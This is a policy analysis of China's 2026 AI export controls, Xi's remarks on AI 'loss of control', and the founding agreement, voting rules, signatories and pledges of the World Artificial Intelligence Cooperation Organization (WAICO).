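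Kimi K3 is above the parameter threshold, but its weights are already public, and the ministries propose to exempt published technology. They also promise near-automatic licences for companies that release restricted technology as open source, according to Xinhua. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already completed registration and may release their models openly and license them abroad, Stan reports. The draft therefore wouldn't end free downloads, but future open releases of the strongest models would need the Chinese government's permission.

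How the controls treat different kinds of access matters more for poor countries. A supplier that installed a restricted model on a foreign hospital's local servers would be exporting technology and would come under the controls, but one that offered the hospital the same model over the internet would not. Unless the supplier also released the weights, online access would be the easier route, and it would leave the hospital more dependent on the supplier.

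China's export controls are not necessarily hypocritical, because Xi opposed "overstretching" national security, which leaves room for using it in moderation. The ministry's spokesperson similarly said, in answers published by the news site Ifeng, that all major economies control such exports to some degree and that China's list is precise and limited. Some of the controls are easy to defend, such as those on AI that writes malicious code by itself. But the Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also want to prevent "the outflow of core technologies", and an American official could say the same about chips. After October, China can still argue that US controls are too broad, but it can no longer credibly object to export controls as such.

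The spokesperson also promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports that WAICO members need for joint work on capacity building. This benefits members by giving them preferential access, although in the 2023 Initiative China opposed forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. China could answer that any country may apply to join.

### Xi's remark on "loss of control"

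Near the end of his 2026 speech, Xi called for constant improvement in measures "to forestall loss of control". Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable" (可控), but that word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or just a preference for Chinese technology. "Loss of control" (失控) more naturally describes AI systems that stop doing what people want.

Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, writes in the DigiChina forum that this was Xi's first known mention of the risk for AI in particular. He had raised it in January at a Politburo study session, but about future technologies in general. She also notes that he distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which could mean that he worries about flaws in the models themselves. But she finds it unclear whether China's leaders are concerned about alignment, the problem of getting an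 AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. In an essay published the day before the speech in the Communist Party's main theory journal, "human control" seemed to have a broader meaning that included preserving human judgment.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees "a subtle but meaningful posture shift". Chinese leaders used to put safety at the bottom of their remarks, but this time Xi gave it a prominent place. Lu thinks this is because Chinese models have nearly caught up, and a government that wants to lead on AI has to engage with other countries' fears. Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic", and adds that China still places only modest requirements on general-purpose models.

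The phrase came up again in October, when the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson offered to work with other countries on the risks of AI proliferation and loss of control, according to Xinhua. That supports Lu's view that the official language has changed, but Arcesati's caution about practice still looks right. Much of the export list concerns sensitive data, hacking tools and chip design, and Asia Society found that China's leading labs generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. Chatham House is more sceptical still, and reads "human control" in China as control by Party bodies such as the internet regulator.

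### What people in developing countries have said

Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, was sympathetic to the Chinese approach. India's World reports that he told a panel at the 2026 conference, "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning," and argued that countries must first be able to seize the opportunities. The 2025 Action Plan has a similar order of priorities, but his remarks did not endorse China's views on sovereignty or chips.

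The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand also praised China at the opening ceremony, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). The ministry combines their remarks with the UN Secretary-General's in one approving paragraph, so readers can't tell who said what. Favourable press coverage can also be weak evidence. Biegon's *Toward a Shared Future*, written for Kenya's public broadcaster, quotes the plan and a Chinese spokesman but no Kenyans, and wrongly describes WAICO as part of the 2025 Action Plan.

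Indian analysts are warier. Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, worries about depending on any foreign technology, "whether American or Chinese", because the supplier can cut off access overnight. This risk applies to online services but not to models already downloaded. His colleague Basu Chandola describes China's policy as "openness to the diffusion of Chinese capabilities", which he distinguishes from an open market or a free flow of information.

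India shows that using Chinese models doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with Chinese arguments. Its government sent officials to the 2026 conference but didn't join WAICO, and it has signed up to Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains, according to PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. Meanwhile, some Indian start-ups build their first versions on American models, then switch to Chinese ones to save money.

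## What WAICO's treaty, its signatories and China's pledges show

According to the Chinese government, 38 countries had become founding members of WAICO by November 2026. India is not one of them. Joining an organisation is a stronger commitment than applauding a speech, but how much stronger depends on what the governments signed.

### What the members agreed to

Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer at the University of the Aegean, goes through the founding agreement article by article. Article 2 lists four aims that few governments would object to: develop human-centred AI that is available to all, widen cooperation in an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment", bridge the AI divide, and deal jointly with AI's risks.

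Under Article 3, WAICO will run a platform that matches suppliers of AI with buyers, help with capacity building, encourage joint research and open-source AI, and work with the UN and other organisations. It will also align its members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. All of this is limited to civilian AI, so nothing here matches the Initiative's request for prudence with military AI.

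Outside observers already disagree about which of these tasks matters most. SESEC lists three priorities: capacity building for developing countries, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. The RCC, a group of communications authorities from post-Soviet states, puts technical standards first, followed by interoperability and open source, in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The agreement covers all of these, and the members will have to decide which comes first.

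Aligning rules is in some tension with respecting national sovereignty, which SESEC also counts among WAICO's principles. The two are compatible if each member freely chooses what to align. In practice, a small country with no rules of its own will probably borrow existing ones, and China has written more AI rules than most other members.

Members share the aim of making AI safe, but none of the functions Magliveras lists involves testing models or reporting accidents. WAICO could still take on such work, because its Council may set up working groups.

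Magliveras describes no duty that would require a WAICO member to regulate AI, share it or stop selling it. The one obligation he singles out is paying the annual contribution. He thinks WAICO could later adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty, but he does not make clear whether such a decision would bind a member that had voted against it. This gap matters because a government willing to join a body that runs training courses might refuse to join one that could overrule its parliament.

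### Votes and money

WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson each year, "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", but the agreement doesn't set out the chairperson's powers. Any state may apply to join, with no entry criteria, and the Council approves applications. The Council can also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers.

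The Council first tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a proposal needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend. If only 26 did and nobody abstained, 18 votes would be enough, which is fewer than half the membership. Magliveras mentions no veto for China or anyone else. These voting rules are a real concession from a government whose 2023 Initiative favoured consensus.

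Magliveras worries more about a tiny WAICO than a large one. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and two members would be a quorum in an organisation of three. He says one vote could then carry a decision, but one out of two is not a majority, so it would take both votes unless one member abstained. He also says a decision would need 13 votes in an organisation of 29, when the correct number is 14. These errors don't undermine his main point, that a three-member WAICO could become a bilateral arrangement, international only in name.

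China's influence in WAICO probably won't depend much on formal votes. Members pay contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, which has ten classes of contributor and an extra one for the least developed countries. WAICO may also take money from companies, individuals and other organisations, and earn revenue from its projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which may not distort WAICO's purposes. But if a Chinese cloud company paid for most of the training, the courses could end up teaching Chinese tools even if the other members outvoted China on every motion.

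The agreement doesn't set the size of members' contributions, so finance ministries don't yet know what membership will cost. A member can leave if it gives at least a year's notice and settles what it owes.

### From signing to a working organisation

Three ratifications is a low threshold compared with the Council of Europe's AI convention, which needs five, including three from the Council's own members. This lets WAICO start quickly, but China and two friendly governments could establish it before any other signatory ratifies.

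China's ratification decision of 6 November is one sentence long and contains no reservations, according to Xinhua's text. On 18 November Russia's government accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, the Russian news site Vesti reports. Acceptance normally has the same legal effect as ratification, so once Russia notifies China, WAICO will need at most one more country.

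The Council can't have held a regular meeting before 9 November, because China was then presenting itself as the first country to ratify. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that day that China would push to get WAICO running, according to Xinhua. He gave no opening date and named nobody to lead it. SESEC, writing after the July signings, described its leadership and governance as unsettled.

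### Who signed

SESEC counts Russia as Asian. The table puts it in Europe, where the UN's statisticians do.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 15 |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
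| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | 4 |
| **Total** | **29** | **8** | **37** |

Dominica signed on 30 July and the other seven latecomers signed a day later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while diplomats in China signed for the rest. Guo's figure of 38 implies that one more member has joined since then, but he didn't name it.

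WAICO's founders are mostly developing countries, along with Russia and some of its neighbours and friends. They are commonly described as countries of the Global South, but Russia, Belarus and Serbia don't fit that description, even on a loose definition. Russia used to sit in the G8, and Serbia is a candidate to join the EU. Six of the original 29 signatories are former Soviet republics.

Many of the largest developing countries were missing from the list of signatories at the end of July: India, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Mexico, Egypt, the Philippines, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Turkey and Thailand. One of them could be the unnamed 38th member. Thailand's absence is the most surprising, since its leader praised China at the opening ceremony the day after the first signing.

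Their reasons are mostly unknown. India's absence may be related to its membership in the US-led Pax Silica group. Others may be waiting for their cabinets to approve the text or to find out what membership would cost, so it would be wrong to count all of them as opponents.

India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS, the bloc named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, but hadn't signed by the end of July. Thirty of the 37 signatories aren't BRICS members. Both facts weaken the theory, which Magliveras relays, that WAICO is an offshoot of the bloc.

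### How much of the world is in WAICO

The 37 signatories make up 19% of the UN's 193 members. Together they have roughly 3.3 billion people, or 40% of the world's 8.2 billion, according to the UN's population estimates for 2025. Without China, they have about 1.9 billion, or 23%.

SESEC cites a higher estimate from the China Centre for International Science and Technology Exchange, which says the members cover "nearly half" of the world's territory and population. The population share is 40%, so "nearly half" is a stretch. The signatories' share of the world's land, excluding Antarctica, is also a little over 40%, and Russia accounts for almost a third of that.

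These totals depend heavily on a few countries. China alone has more than 40% of the signatories' population. If India joined, the signatories' share of world population would rise to about 58%, a larger increase than the last eight signatories contributed combined.

The population of WAICO's member countries is a poor measure of its influence in AI. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities, and China is the only one that makes models near the frontier. If WAICO adopted a safety rule, the only leading developers it could reach through its members would be Chinese. The rule might still matter a lot, because people around the world use Chinese models. It would reach OpenAI, Google or Anthropic only if they wanted to sell in member countries that had put the rule into law.

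### China's pledges

At the July 2026 conference, Xi promised that China would provide 5,000 training places over five years, set up AI cooperation centres with six regional bodies, and supply an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries.

The training pledge comes to 1,000 places a year. If China shared them equally among the other 36 countries that signed in July, each would get about 28 a year, or 139 over the five years. If it shared them among the 130 or so developing countries in the Group of 77, their main caucus at the UN, each would get seven or eight a year.

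Training 28 officials and engineers a year could make a visible difference in Lesotho, which has a little over two million people, but would make little difference in Indonesia, which has 286 million. The value also depends on what counts as a "place", since a week's seminar and a two-year master's degree would each count as one. Even at $10,000 a place, the programme would cost $50 million, which is small for a government that wants to lead the world in closing the AI divide.

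The weather system may turn out to be the most useful of the three. A country doesn't need an AI industry to benefit from a flood warning, and outsiders can check whether 30 countries have received the system and whether the warnings arrive on time. The system would do less for capacity building if China ran the model and the other countries only received the forecasts.

The broader cooperation plan that China issued the same month has no amounts or dates, so it is much harder to check than Xi's promises.

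It is too early to expect China to have delivered much of what it pledged, and Guo gave no evidence in his November remarks that it had delivered any. He said WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building, but did not say how many people had been trained or centres opened. The ratification process doesn't excuse delay, because Xi made the pledges on China's behalf and China can start on them before WAICO legally exists.

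Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thinks WAICO mostly packages bilateral work that China was already doing, and the pledges fit her view well. China decides on the training places and presumably pays for them, and it could have offered them all without founding an organisation. The supply-and-demand platform also looks a lot like trade promotion.

Repackaging can still be useful. A health ministry that wants a data centre currently has to find the right Chinese department, bank and company, and a working Secretariat could save it months. Members could also compare the deals that China offers each of them, which is harder when every deal is bilateral. It would count against Blablová's view if the Council funded a project that China hadn't proposed, or if Brazil or Malaysia ran one for other members.

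### Does WAICO compete with the UN?

In the 2025 Action Plan, China called the UN the "main channel" for governing digital technology. A year later it hosted the founding of an AI organisation outside the UN, which is awkward to reconcile with that position.

The strongest support for China's case comes from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." He evidently saw no need to treat WAICO as a rival to the UN, at least in public and as a guest in Shanghai.

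His description is too favourable on one point, since the Initiative envisaged an institution inside the UN. His remark about seats at the table is also an argument for the UN's own dialogue on AI governance, which is open to all 193 members and held its first session in July 2026.

The agreement gives China a reasonable defence. One of WAICO's functions is to promote "convergence" with the UN's work on AI, and SESEC lists helping to implement the Global Digital Compact among its tasks. Nothing in the UN Charter stops states from founding specialised bodies outside the UN, and they have done so many times. The General Assembly set up no fund when it passed China's 2024 resolution on capacity building, so a body that paid for training would provide money that the resolution did not.

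Critics see WAICO as an attempt to build a parallel system. SESEC says it can be read as an effort "to shape an alternative governance architecture, rather than accepting existing rules", and calls it a developing-country counterpart to the OECD's Global Partnership on AI. With that partnership, rich democracies formed their own AI club outside the UN first, so they have little standing to complain that China has done the same. But China complained about exclusive groups and promised something better, so it has set itself a higher standard.

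Magliveras is blunter about the UN, calling it "in tatters". He thinks its current work on AI can't produce binding law and that newcomers will try to usurp its role. He asks how the UN's scientific panel could leave WAICO's rules out of any treaty it drafted if WAICO did write binding ones. He gives WAICO too much credit. A rule that 38 countries had adopted would have some influence at the UN, but the United States, the EU and India would not have helped write it and would have no reason to treat it as a starting point.

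Basu, whom Magliveras cites, makes the more modest and more plausible suggestion that China could use WAICO to influence discussions at the UN. Members that had already agreed on a text in Shanghai could arrive in New York as a bloc. The EU's members do this routinely, so it would not be improper, but the real bargaining would then have taken place outside the "main channel".

WAICO's effect on the UN's role depends largely on which work it prioritizes. The agreement allows it to train people and match hospitals with suppliers, which would leave that role intact. It also allows WAICO to align "governance rules" among members, which overlaps directly with the purpose of the UN dialogue.

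### Why a signature is weak evidence of agreement

The 37 signatures are poor evidence of support for China's view of sovereignty and American chip controls, because so much of the agreement is uncontroversial. Magliveras's account of it contains nothing like the Initiative's opposition to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". A government could think the US controls justified and still sign up to bridging the AI divide.

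Signing also committed a country to little. It created no full membership duties before ratification, and a country that ratifies can leave with a year's notice. In return, a government might gain training, computing power and goodwill from a major trading partner. China's later promise of easier technology exports for members is a more concrete reason to join.

Those who have welcomed WAICO tend to talk about these benefits. TICON Africa, a technology association, called it a significant opportunity to strengthen AI capabilities and speed up digital transformation, according to ITEdgeNews' *TICON Africa backs global AI cooperation body*. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, went further and praised China's leadership in setting WAICO up, Xinhua reports. That is clear political support for China as a founder of institutions, but it falls well short of endorsing China's position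 on internet censorship.

The signatories' motives surely also differ. Iran, Russia, Cuba and Venezuela have long clashed with the United States over sanctions and probably agree fully with China's complaint about coercive measures. Kenya and Indonesia have less of a grievance and more to gain from training.

Several signatories have also joined Western-led groups. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership on AI, the body to which SESEC compares WAICO, and Georgia has signed the Council of Europe's convention. These governments evidently don't think that joining China's organisation means taking China's side. Belonging to both makes sense for middle-sized countries without their own frontier models, and they will probably keep doing so until someone forces them to choose.
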